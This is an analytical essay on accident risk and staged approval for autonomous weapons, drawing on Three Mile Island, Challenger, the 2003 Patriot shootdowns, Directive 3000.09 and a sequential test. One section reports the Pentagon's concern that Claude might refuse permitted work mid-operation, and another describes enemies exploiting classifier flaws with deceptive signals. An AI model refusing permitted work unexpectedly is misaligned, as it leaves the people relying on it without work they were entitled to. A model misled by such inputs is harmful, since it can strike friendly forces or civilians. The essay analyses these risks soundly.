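The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that "normal accidents" are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that nobody foresaw. Tight coupling means that one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene.

The standard example is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Moisture from a leaking seal got into an unrelated system and shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag for other equipment hid the light that would have shown this. A relief valve then stuck open, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators took eight minutes to discover the closed valve and two hours and 20 minutes to discover the open one.

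UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) predicts that at least some autonomous weapons will be complex and tightly coupled, or will belong to larger systems that are. Removing a human check tightens the coupling further. Scharre compares an operator who approves each target to the "circuit breakers" that stop trading when share prices fall too fast. In May 2010, automated trading helped drive the Dow Jones index down by nearly 10 per cent within minutes. Regulators can halt trading, but nobody could call a halt if two armies' weapons began reacting to each other.

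Perrow's theory is hard to use in setting limits because it gives no accident rate. Its claim that accidents will happen eventually could mean one a month or one a century. Some organisations have also run dangerous systems with very few accidents. Between 1915 and 1963, the U.S. Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat. After the last of those losses, it began SUBSAFE, a programme of strict checks on design, materials, construction and testing. By 2003 the Navy had lost only one more submarine, the USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which it had never certified under the programme.

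SUBSAFE is good evidence that care can make accidents rare, but the Navy achieved this by tightening its controls and keeping them tight. Scharre doubts that armed forces across many countries could apply the same rigour to every autonomous weapon. Doing so would be especially difficult for cheap drones whose software changes every few weeks.

### Enemies who find a flaw

An enemy can turn a rare error into a common one. Suppose a radio signal makes a drone treat the nearest vehicle as an enemy missile launcher, and drones encounter this signal by chance once in 100,000 engagements. The fleet has a 90 per cent chance of completing 10,000 engagements without the error appearing. But an enemy who discovers the flaw can transmit the signal whenever the drones pass over their own side's convoys.

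An enemy that discovers a flaw in an autonomous weapon has a reason to save it for an important battle, so a clean record doesn't show that the flaw is still secret. If the army has removed its human checks by then, the enemy can do more damage before anyone notices. Scharre points out that a soldier who hears a radio order to attack friendly forces will probably suspect a trick, while software lacks the flexibility to question it. Confidence scores may not help either. Scharre cites a 2015 study in which image classifiers were more than 99.6 per cent confident that pictures resembling static showed animals or other objects.

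Armies use decoys and camouflage because people can be deceived too, and engineers can often correct software faster than an army can retrain its soldiers. Both points weaken the assumption that human operators are always safer. But engineers can correct the software only after someone has recognised the deception.

Scharre calls it a strange choice to cut a weapon's radio link to keep hackers out, because malicious software can still enter during maintenance and the users would lose their chance to recall the weapon.

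### How people get used to warning signs

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, after hot gas escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets. Rubber seals meant to contain the gas had been damaged on earlier flights, but NASA had kept flying. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". Each time the shuttle returned safely, engineers and managers came to see a little more damage as acceptable, without believing they were breaking their own safety rules.

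When gas burned a third of the way through a seal on an earlier shuttle flight, NASA described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, replied that the design did not allow for any erosion, so the damage was a sign that something was wrong, not a measure of the remaining safety. He compared taking reassurance from earlier successful flights to taking it from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

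Scharre also cites Feynman's finding that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 flights, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. If the managers had been right, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one, but it lost *Columbia* fewer than 100 flights after *Challenger*.

A weapon's record can hide warning signs if an army counts only the errors that end in losses. Suppose an air-defence system misidentifies friendly aircraft ten times, and each misidentification has a 5 per cent chance of ending in a shootdown. There is about a 60 per cent chance that no aircraft will be lost, in which case a count of shootdowns would miss all ten errors.

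An army cannot ground a weapon for every anomaly, and engineers may learn that one they once feared is harmless. They can reasonably accept an anomaly if they have found its cause and shown why it will not lead to an accident, but not if their only new evidence is that nothing bad has happened yet.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, after years in which the U.S. Army had grown more relaxed in its use of automation. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, gives an insider's account in *Patriot Wars* (2017).

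Patriot has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each shot, and an automatic mode, in which the system fires unless an operator stops it. The manufacturer adapted the automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for destroying nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, among aircraft, where it is easier to mistake one object for another. Early studies suggested that the automatic mode was too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode.

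That restriction weakened after the Gulf War of 1991. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for semi-automatic control, so crews used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of close calls with friendly aircraft, but no accident followed. The Army became complacent and began to trust the automatic mode too much. In 1992 Hawley urged the people developing Patriot and its training to be cautious and wrote a paper explaining why, but "got nowhere".

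Training had also exposed a serious fault in Mode IV, the coded radio exchange that friendly aircraft were supposed to use to identify themselves. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that Mode IV performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many exercises, and was "puzzled" that nobody had shown enough resolve to fix it. Scharre adds that Patriot crews had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

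In late March 2003, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado as an anti-radar missile. The Mode IV identification system did not correct the mistake, and the battery fired, killing both crew members. Scharre writes that the battery was in semi-automatic mode and that an operator approved the shot. The Defense Science Board describes Patriot's operating procedures in the war as largely automatic, with operators trained to trust the software. Even if an operator did approve the shot, the human check therefore offered little protection. A day later, a Patriot battery's radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired on the battery and destroyed the radar but killed no one.

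Commanders responded by putting the launchers on standby, so the system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, interference produced a false ballistic-missile track on the radar. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare for a possible shot. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired at once. The missile hit a U.S. Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Investigators never established why it hit that aircraft, although its seeker may have locked on after launch. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer for failing to stop the missile in flight. Hawley considered this unfair because the crews in both accidents had done what the Army trained them to do.

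Patriot performed its main task well. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and the board judged eight of those engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so the two shootdowns amount to roughly one in 20,500 flights. They were also two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 per cent, which Army investigators called unacceptable. The two rates differ so much because friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The automatic mode's earlier success against Scuds gave little indication of how often it would mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile in such crowded skies.

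Scharre treats the shootdowns as examples of Perrow's normal accidents. That explanation fits the false radar track and the misunderstood order better than it fits the identification fault, which the Army knew about. *Machine Failing* (2024) uses Patriot as one of four cases to support a different theory, that military accidents result partly from flaws in how armed forces buy and develop software. If that theory is right, better development could prevent many accidents that seem inevitable under Perrow's theory.

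The Defense Science Board recommended fixing Mode IV, sharing more information between air-defence systems, and giving operators more control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also suggested safe corridors for returning aircraft. Scharre reported in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the shootdowns and that operators now trained on similar scenarios. But Hawley wrote a year later that the Army still did not fully understand how Patriot's surroundings differed from those Safeguard's designers had in mind.

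### Lavender and the vanishing check

The Israeli army reportedly relaxed human checks on Lavender, a program that recommends targets but is not an autonomous weapon, after one sample suggested it was about 90 per cent accurate. According to the magazine +972, officers then spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

Sampling can be a sensible basis for reducing individual checks, and a careful study of 300 names may reveal more than a hurried look at 30,000. But the result applies only while the method of selection stays the same. Intelligence officers told +972 that the number of names rose and fell with the cut-off score they chose. Suppose 90 per cent of the 1,000 people with the highest scores are correct matches, and the army then lowers the cut-off to add another 1,000, of whom only 60 per cent are correct. Accuracy for the whole list falls to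 75 per cent. Repeated sampling would reveal the drop, but checking whether each person was male would not.

The Israeli military denies using an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and says that analysts must examine every target. If this account is accurate, the army did not loosen its checks in the way +972 reported. To settle the matter, an outside investigator would need records of how long analysts spent on each name and how often they rejected one.

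### Why loosening is hard to reverse

Limits become harder to restore as an army adapts to working without them. This weakens the argument that an army can loosen limits early and tighten them again if something goes wrong. Suppose 100 operators each review 20 targets a day, which allows 2,000 attacks. The army then removes the review, expands to 10,000 attacks a day and moves the operators to other jobs. Restoring the review would take 500 operators. If the army could bring back only the original 100, it would have to cut its attacks by four-fifths in the middle of a war.

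The remaining operators may also be out of practice. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected, leaving the pilots to fly by hand. Scharre notes that the aircraft was still flying normally, but the pilots misread its behaviour and stalled it. All 228 people on board died. Scharre partly blames confusing automation. French investigators recommended that pilots practise flying by hand at high altitude more, since they rarely have to do it. An army could maintain its operators' skills with regular exercises, as airlines do with simulators, although this would use some of the staff time that automation was supposed to save.

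Competition can also make limits harder to restore. Scharre expects rivals to seek greater speed, which requires more automation and speeds up the fighting further. An army that restores a ten-second human check may be at a disadvantage against one that has not. The same pressure affects testing. In September 2026 Hegseth announced a new command for autonomous warfare and complained that the pace of war was changing faster than "the process to support it". According to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), the Pentagon will test autonomous systems in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat, to decide which to deploy rapidly in larger numbers. If a fault appears after that, the army will have many more weapons to withdraw.

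Competition does not justify removing every check. Scharre argues that in many missions a person could authorise targets with little delay, because modern missiles already steer themselves after launch. Armies have also restored limits after accidents. Commanders restricted Patriot within days of the first shootdown, and the Army later changed its training. But those changes followed the deaths of allied aircrew, which investigators could hardly overlook. Commanders may feel much less pressure to restore a check after a drone kills civilians behind enemy lines.

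### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A supplier can also refuse to let its customer loosen a limit. In February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, refused to allow the company's Claude models in fully autonomous weapons, citing reliability. The Pentagon wanted Claude to be available for "all lawful uses". Negotiations failed, and on 3 March Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, barring its products from Pentagon contracts. Hegseth and President Trump accused Anthropic of endangering American lives with ideological posturing, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

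Amodei's argument mostly concerned wrongful engagements, which could kill soldiers and civilians. In court, the Pentagon's case was that it feared Claude might refuse to work in the middle of an operation, which could lead to missed targets. In September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one that the department could reasonably worry that a system relying on Claude might "fail to engage". According to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*, the judges noted that restrictions in Claude had stopped it from performing tasks for government users. They also cited a dispute over whether Anthropic's contract allowed the use of Claude in an overseas military operation.

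Both fears can be justified. A commander needs to know in advance what a system will refuse to do as much as what it might wrongly attack. A commander could plan around a clear ban on autonomous weapons, because the Pentagon could use another system for the job, but not around unexpected refusals during permitted work. It is also fair to object to a private company deciding how an elected government defends the country. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, welcomed the ruling because no company would "insert their opinions in the chain of command". Anthropic can reply that a supplier is entitled to withhold a product it considers unsafe for a particular use. None of this shows that Claude or any similar model is reliable enough to choose targets alone, and the judges did not have to decide whether it is.

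The legal dispute is unresolved. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down a parallel designation under another law and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law in Lin's case requires a supplier to have a bad motive, whereas the appeals court held that the law in its case does not. The dissenting appeals judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had meant to guard against threats such as foreign sabotage, not against an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products.

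On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

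### Do armed forces have reason enough to be careful?

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, argues that armed forces have their own reasons to demand reliability. A weapon that fails can lose a battle or kill the soldiers who launched it, and commanders dislike weapons they cannot control. If so, outsiders may be exaggerating the danger that armies will rush unreliable weapons into use.

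Patriot's history partly supports this view. The Army's first guidance kept crews from using a mode that studies had found unsuitable, and its investigators refused to excuse an 18 per cent rate of friendly fire. Yet the Army, which had strong reason to protect friendly aircraft, left Mode IV unrepaired after it failed repeatedly in exercises. Officials wanted a reliable weapon, but they did not act on unwelcome evidence while the weapon seemed to be working.

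Military self-interest also protects some people better than others. An army soon notices when it loses its own aircraft, or when a tank that its weapons missed fires on its troops. A wrongful engagement that kills civilians in a distant town may do the army no military harm. Horowitz's argument is therefore strongest for faults that are frequent, visible and dangerous to the weapon's own side. It is much weaker for rare shared failures and for errors that harm civilians on the other side of the front.

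## Who may accept the risk, and how approval can follow the evidence

Commanders have less reason to look for errors that harm only civilians on the other side, so it matters who else must approve an autonomous weapon before they can use it. In the United States, three senior officials must approve most such weapons before full-scale development and again before fielding. They have to review a weapon again only if it, or the way forces use it, changes substantially. A long record of good or bad performance does not by itself require another review.

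### The American approval rules

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 sets these rules. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer, take part in both approvals. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the approval before development, and the under secretary who oversees buying and maintaining equipment joins them for the one before fielding.

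Before development, the officials examine the design and the plans for testing it. They must confirm that commanders will be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" and that the design takes account of risks to people and things that are not targets. Before fielding, they examine results, and testers must have assessed the weapon's reliability in realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, with more rigour where an unintended engagement would do more harm. Engineers must have shown that they can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves. The armed service that owns the weapon must be monitoring for changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use that could make it fail.

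None of these requirements is numerical. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 government paper as saying that no fixed level of human judgement suits every weapon. It adds that judgement does not require manual control. A careful decision about where and when to launch may be enough. The directive requires the under secretary for research and engineering to oversee work on "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability", but sets no thresholds itself. The three officials therefore decide case by case how much error is acceptable, and outsiders can't see what they decided.

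Several kinds of weapon are exempt from the senior review, though they still need ordinary testing and a legal review. The exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode; supervised weapons that defend crewed bases and vehicles against fast or massed attacks; supervised weapons that defend deployed drones and uncrewed boats; and autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment. These exemptions depend on a weapon's purpose, not its error rate. A Patriot battery in automatic mode would probably be exempt, despite the shootdowns of 2003.

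For ordinary safety hazards, who can accept a risk depends on its size. Under the system that accompanies the safety standard MIL-STD-882, a programme manager can accept low and medium risks, while serious risks go to a more senior acquisition official and high risks to the service's head of acquisition. Serious and high risks also need the agreement of representatives of the troops who will use the equipment, but nobody in the process represents the civilians who live near the target.

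In cases of urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review, but not the testing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the department must now notify Congress of any waiver and report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed.

The definition of fielding leaves a less obvious gap, because it excludes testing, exercises and experiments. The combat trials that Hegseth plans look like operational use, which requires approval, but an official in a hurry could skip approval by calling them experiments.

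### The overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews of it. President Trump signed the memorandum on 5 June, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, so the deadline was 3 September. No new version had become public by early December, so outsiders can consult only the 2023 text. The department may have revised the directive without publishing the new version. The law requires it to report any change, with its reasons, to the defence committees in Congress within 30 days, but not to tell the public.

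NSPM-11 gives mixed signals about what a revision would contain. It orders agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers" to rapid deployment, but it also requires military AI to be reliable, controllable and robust. It defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, even outside the intended operating conditions. Few learned classifiers would meet that standard if officials applied it literally.

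Yearly reviews would let the department respond to new evidence, but each one would also give officials a chance to relax the rules a little, much as NASA came to accept slightly more seal damage after each shuttle flight. One safeguard would be to compare every revision with the original 2012 directive as well as the previous year's text, so that a series of small changes could not pass unnoticed.

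In April the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, a revised manual on choosing targets, which suggests that some planners expect military systems to become more autonomous. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the manual's vision of "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The manual also warns that fast-moving wars may require completely autonomous systems. These passages come from a chapter about the future, and the manual acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" in relying on AI alone.

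In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a defence official said that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been in the loop. That is wrong, because the directive sets out how officials may approve weapons that select and engage targets with no further human action. The mistake could mislead people about the risk, since anyone who believes a person approves every attack has little reason to ask how often a weapon errs on its own.

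### Counting delay as a risk

On 28 September 2026, Hegseth signed a memorandum to speed up the approval of counter-drone systems, which range from passive sensors to weapons that shoot drones down. The memorandum does not amend Directive 3000.09 or the rules on when troops may use these systems. But a supervised gun that defends a crewed base against massed drone attacks is already exempt from the senior review, so the ordinary safety and legal reviews that Hegseth wants to speed up are most of the checks it must pass before use.

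ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that, under the memo, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the system. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the Pentagon's counter-drone work. If an official does not respond within 30 days, the requester must notify Hegseth's front office. Lawyers should finish reviewing a weapon within 10 days of receiving the information they need.

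Comparing the risk of delay with the risk of a fault is better than ignoring either. Suppose a month's delay for review leaves a base with a 6 per cent chance of a drone attack that would kill one person, or 0.06 expected deaths. Suppose also that the new gun has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault that would bring down an airliner with 100 people aboard. If the review would find that fault, it would prevent 0.1 expected deaths and justify the delay. If the chance of such a fault were 1 in 10,000, the review would prevent only 0.01 expected deaths, fewer than the 0.06 expected from the delay.

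Officials can make that comparison fairly only if they have to justify approvals as well as denials. The department's announcement, reprinted by The St. Kitts Nevis Observer as *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, requires a documented rationale for every denial but mentions no such requirement for approvals. An official who refuses must explain at once, while one who approves a faulty system may have changed jobs before the fault appears. The announcement rules out compromising the safety of the public or service members, but an official who expects a call from the secretary's office will still find it easier to approve.

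Hegseth also told officials to issue interim, conditional or time-limited approvals when testing supports "low or manageable risk". That could be a sensible way to stage approval, because troops get a defence they need while the evidence is still coming in. But "manageable" could cover almost any risk that someone has a plan for. ExecutiveGov also describes operators using the systems while others complete the longer-term documentation, which ties the interim period to paperwork. An approval that followed the evidence would lapse unless the system performed well enough in use, even if the paperwork were complete.

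The corrected version of 5 November changed little of this. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reports that it instructs officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The stated correction was administrative. It removed references to a deputy general counsel who was to provide legal assistance and help coordinate a review before fielding. Lawyers in the Pentagon's central office still receive completed legal reviews, but these now go through the legal adviser of the task force, which is charged with speeding up approvals.

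Civil aviation has a separate safeguard. Under a November agreement between government agencies, the aviation regulator assesses the safety of counter-drone systems and can restrict airspace (Vincent 2026, *Agencies agree to counter unauthorized drones without compromising civilian safety*). This gives a body outside the armed forces a say in the risk to the people most exposed to an error at home. No comparable agency has a say in the risk to civilians near a foreign battlefield.

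### Does retraining count as a material change?

Under the memorandum, the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system, configuration and use unless a "material change creates a new risk". This rule prevents needless reviews when five bases buy the same jammer. It is harder to apply to a gun after the manufacturer retrains its image classifier, because the barrel, camera and computer are unchanged but the gun may now select different targets.

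Directive 3000.09 also requires appropriate checks that any change to a weapon after its first operational testing has not weakened critical safety features. The Congressional Research Service cites machine learning as one possible cause of such changes. A new senior review is needed only if the algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that they fall outside the earlier approval. A retrained classifier therefore always needs some testing under the directive, but does not always need another senior review.

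There is a strong case for presuming that retraining is material, since Bansal's experiments showed that even a more accurate version can make errors its users don't expect. The memorandum's wording is nearly circular, because officials are supposed to know that a change creates a new risk before they order the review that would reveal it. A new risk could therefore go undetected while the old review remains in force.

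Manufacturers can object that a full review after every update would leave troops with old software while the enemy changes its drones each month, and that an out-of-date classifier also makes errors. The directive requires weapons that engineers can reprogram quickly, which would be pointless if approving each correction took half a year.

A graded check would address much of that objection. Testers could keep a library of, say, 3,000 recorded scenes and run both versions of the software on all of them. If the new version corrects 40 old errors and introduces 12 new ones, testers need to examine only those 12. Missing twelve more drones in heavy rain might be acceptable, but if the new version fires on even one helicopter that the old version would have spared, the gun should return to the stage where an operator approves each shot. The library would have to grow, and testers would have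 to keep part of it from the manufacturer, or engineers would soon tune the software to pass the check. Some new live trials would still be necessary because the library can't reveal errors in scenes that nobody has recorded.

### What officials know about their own projects

Rules about retesting work only if someone monitors the weapon after it enters service. An October 2026 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, suggests that this may not always happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that the GAO surveyed 10 officials about 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. The projects included tools for identifying targets, processing surveillance and improving tactical decisions.

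Three of the 10 officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. Four reported that their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI, which are nonbinding guidance. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in the field. This is not necessarily a bad sign, because a team that looks for risks will usually find some, and the other four may have looked less hard.

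The sample is too small to describe the whole department. Even if the GAO had chosen the 10 projects at random, a result of three out of 10 would be consistent with anything from about 7 to 65 per cent of all projects. Some of the 10 were at an early stage, when officials might reasonably not have decided how to monitor them, and not all were weapons. The finding on staffing does not depend on the sample. By February 2026 the Pentagon had filled only three of the 10 posts it authorised in 2023 for the division that helps teach its staff about the principles, and it was unlikely to fill the rest. It agreed with the GAO's recommendations to address the shortage and clarify who oversees the work, but had done neither by 22 October.

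The Senate's draft of the 2027 defence bill would make the Pentagon report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing, according to NOTUS. It would also write some of the directive's testing rules into law, so the department could not drop them on its own. The draft had not reached the Senate floor when NOTUS described it in June. If the definition of an incident covers only deaths and damage, Congress will not hear about the near misses that give the earliest warning.

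The new Autonomous Warfare Command will also affect who learns what. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should begin operating by 1 October 2027 and that the Pentagon plans to choose its commander by 7 January. Creating the command requires an act of Congress, but according to the memo, Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress does not act.

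A single headquarters could improve safety by combining the weapons records that the Army, Navy and Air Force now keep separately, which could reveal a shared fault sooner. But its mission is to build up uncrewed forces rapidly, and it is also seeking powers to buy equipment. An organisation that buys a weapon, fields it and reports on its success has a reason to read ambiguous results favourably. If the command also gained the authority to accept risk, the three officials' review would be one of the few checks by people with less at stake in the programme.

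### Geneva, Australia and Britain

No treaty will settle these questions soon. In November 2026, states at the review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed on a two-year plan that does not commit them to negotiate a treaty. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a United Nations General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons and only three (Belarus, North Korea and Russia) voted against, but such resolutions are not binding. National rules will therefore control approval until at least late 2028.

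Many countries start from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. In a 2019 paper for the Geneva talks, Australia described a "system of control" that builds on this requirement. It begins with design, testing and legal review, continues with training and certification, then sets limits on each use and ends with an evaluation after the operation. Unlike a single approval before fielding, the evaluation gives the people who set the next operation's limits a chance to learn from the last one.

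Britain also carries out Article 36 reviews. Under its 2024 rules on dependable AI, each major defence organisation has a named senior officer who answers for its responsible use of AI. One named person may feel more responsible for an error than three officials who signed together, but that person belongs to the organisation that wants the weapon.

A legal review can't replace an error limit, because it determines only whether forces could use the weapon lawfully in some circumstances. A drone that often errs might pass because using it over an empty sea would be lawful. States have no duty to publish their reviews and rarely do, so it is hard to tell how any state treats a weapon whose software changes after the review.

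### Staged approval, step by step

A staged approval starts narrow, widens as evidence accumulates, and narrows again when the evidence turns unfavorable or goes out of date. It could apply, for example, to an automatic gun that protects an air base from small drones. The gun's worst error would be to fire at a helicopter.

The approving officials first write down where, against which targets, in what weather and with which software version the gun may fire. To begin with, they might allow it to fire only in clear weather, in airspace closed to friendly aircraft, and with an operator approving each shot.

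**2. Set a limit.** They decide how many wrongful engagements and missed targets they will accept at each stage, what testers will measure those numbers against, and how confident testers must be that the gun stays within the limit. They do this before the trials, because afterwards the results will influence what seems reasonable. Nobody whose career depends on fielding the gun should set the limit.

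**3. Collecting trials.** Testers can let the software choose targets while the gun is locked, then compare its choices with what was in the sky. They can run thousands of trials this way to see whether the software chooses a helicopter, without endangering anyone. Once operators start approving real shots, the log must include every choice they reject.

**4. Permission widens when the gun meets the preset error limit.** Officials should relax one condition at a time. If they allow automatic fire and night operation in the same week and errors rise, they won't know which change was responsible. Each stage expands the range of conditions in which the gun may operate, or its freedom within them, but the error limit never rises.

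**5. The permission should narrow after specified failures or changes.** A rule might return the gun to operator approval the same day if it makes two wrongful engagements in a block of 100. A gun that errs once in 500 engagements would trigger this rule by chance in about 2 per cent of blocks, while one that had deteriorated to an error rate of 3 per cent would trigger it in about 80 per cent. Retraining, a move to another base or a new type of enemy drone should also narrow the permission until testers have checked the gun again. Missing data should narrow it too, because a unit that stops reporting errors may still be having them.

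The last step is the hardest to carry out, and each expansion of approval must leave enough trained operators to return to the previous stage. A preset rule also gives units a reason to hide errors, because a unit that reports two loses its automatic gun. Commanders could reduce this incentive by having someone outside the unit review the recordings and by never punishing crews for reporting errors.

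Officials can also contain shared failures by increasing the number of guns in stages, allowing perhaps five during the early trials and 20 later. If the army needs more guns sooner, officials can run more trials each week without lowering the bound.

### A test that stops when the evidence is strong enough

Step 4 needs a rule for deciding when the gun has performed well enough. Testers who check after every trial and stop when the results look good will approve too many bad guns. The statistician Abraham Wald solved this problem during the Second World War for American weapons inspectors, who wanted to stop testing as soon as the answer was clear.

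Suppose testers show the locked gun one friendly aircraft at a time. They want to reject a gun that wrongly selects 10 per cent of them and accept one that selects 2 per cent. These rates are far too high for live fire near helicopters, but they keep the numbers in the example small. After each trial, the testers divide the probability of the results so far with a 2 per cent gun by their probability with a 10 per cent gun. A correct decision multiplies this ratio by 0.98 / 0.90, or about 1.09, and an error multiplies it by 0.02 / 0.10, or 0.2. The testers widen the gun's permission if the ratio reaches 19 and stop if it falls to 1/19. These limits keep the chance of accepting a 10 per cent gun to about 5 per cent, and likewise the chance of rejecting a 2 per cent gun.

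The same rule works as a points score. The gun starts at zero, gains one point for each correct decision and loses 19 for each error. It passes at +35 and fails at −35.

| Errors so far | Passes after this many trials | Fails if the errors all fall within the first |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 35 | – |
| 1 | 55 | – |
| 2 | 75 | 5 trials |
| 3 | 95 | 25 trials |
| 4 | 115 | 45 trials |

If the gun makes 11 correct decisions and then selects a friendly helicopter on the twelfth trial, its score drops from 11 to −8. If it makes no more errors, it reaches 35 on trial 55 and passes. Three errors in the first 25 trials would end the test.

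A fixed test could rule out a 10 per cent error rate with only 29 trials, provided that none of them produced an error. But a good gun, with an error rate of 2 per cent, would fail that test 44 per cent of the time. Wald's method requires six more error-free trials, but it lets testers continue after an error without making the test invalid, so the good gun passes at least about 95 per cent of the time. A gun with a 5 per cent error rate gains and loses points equally fast on average and has a roughly even chance of passing. Its score may take a long time to reach either a pass or a fail, so testers should set a maximum number of trials.

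Testing against a realistic limit takes more trials. To distinguish an error rate of 1 per cent from one of 0.2 per cent with the same confidence, testers need 366 trials without an error, plus about 200 more for each error. They must also reset the score to zero when the gun moves to a new stage, because performance in clear weather is weak evidence of performance in fog. Like the fixed test, the method assumes that trials are independent, so 35 passes by the same helicopter on one sunny afternoon would not be enough.

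### How twin-engine airliners won longer routes

Civil aviation has used staged approval for decades. In 1953 American regulators generally barred two-engine airliners from flying more than 60 minutes from an airport, measured at the aircraft's speed on one engine. Piston engines failed often, and an aircraft that lost one over an ocean had only the other to rely on. Jet engines proved much more reliable, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began allowing 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 in 1988. In 2007 it issued rules for even longer distances, and some Boeing 777s and 787s may now fly up to 330 minutes from an airport.

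Each extension required a lower rate of engine shutdowns across the world fleet. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance that both engines stop on an eight-hour flight. The estimates assume that the engines fail independently and that the aircraft is always as far from an airport as the rules allow (330 minutes for the longest routes).

| Permitted time from an airport | Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine hours | Chance of losing both engines |
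|---|---:|---:|
| Up to 120 minutes | 0.05 | 1 in 12.5 million |
| Up to 180 minutes | 0.02 | 1 in 52 million |
| More than 180 minutes | 0.01 | 1 in 114 million |

Regulators gave airlines with good engines more freedom but demanded fewer failures in return, so the estimated risk fell even as the distances grew. An army that followed this example would let a weapon search for longer or over a wider area only after its error rate had dropped, because more searching gives it more chances to make a mistake.

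Approval also came in stages and could be cut back. An aircraft and engine combination normally needed 250,000 engine hours in service before approval, which a fleet of 20 aircraft flying 12 hours a day would reach in about 17 months. At the 180-minute limit of 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine hours, that many hours would produce about five shutdowns, enough for a rough estimate of the rate. Airlines usually needed a year's experience at 120 minutes before they could apply for 180. In April 2018, after cracks appeared in compressor blades of some Rolls-Royce engines, the FAA cut the permitted time for the Boeing 787s that used them from 330 minutes to 140. It feared that if one engine stopped, the extra strain on the other during a long diversion could make it fail too.

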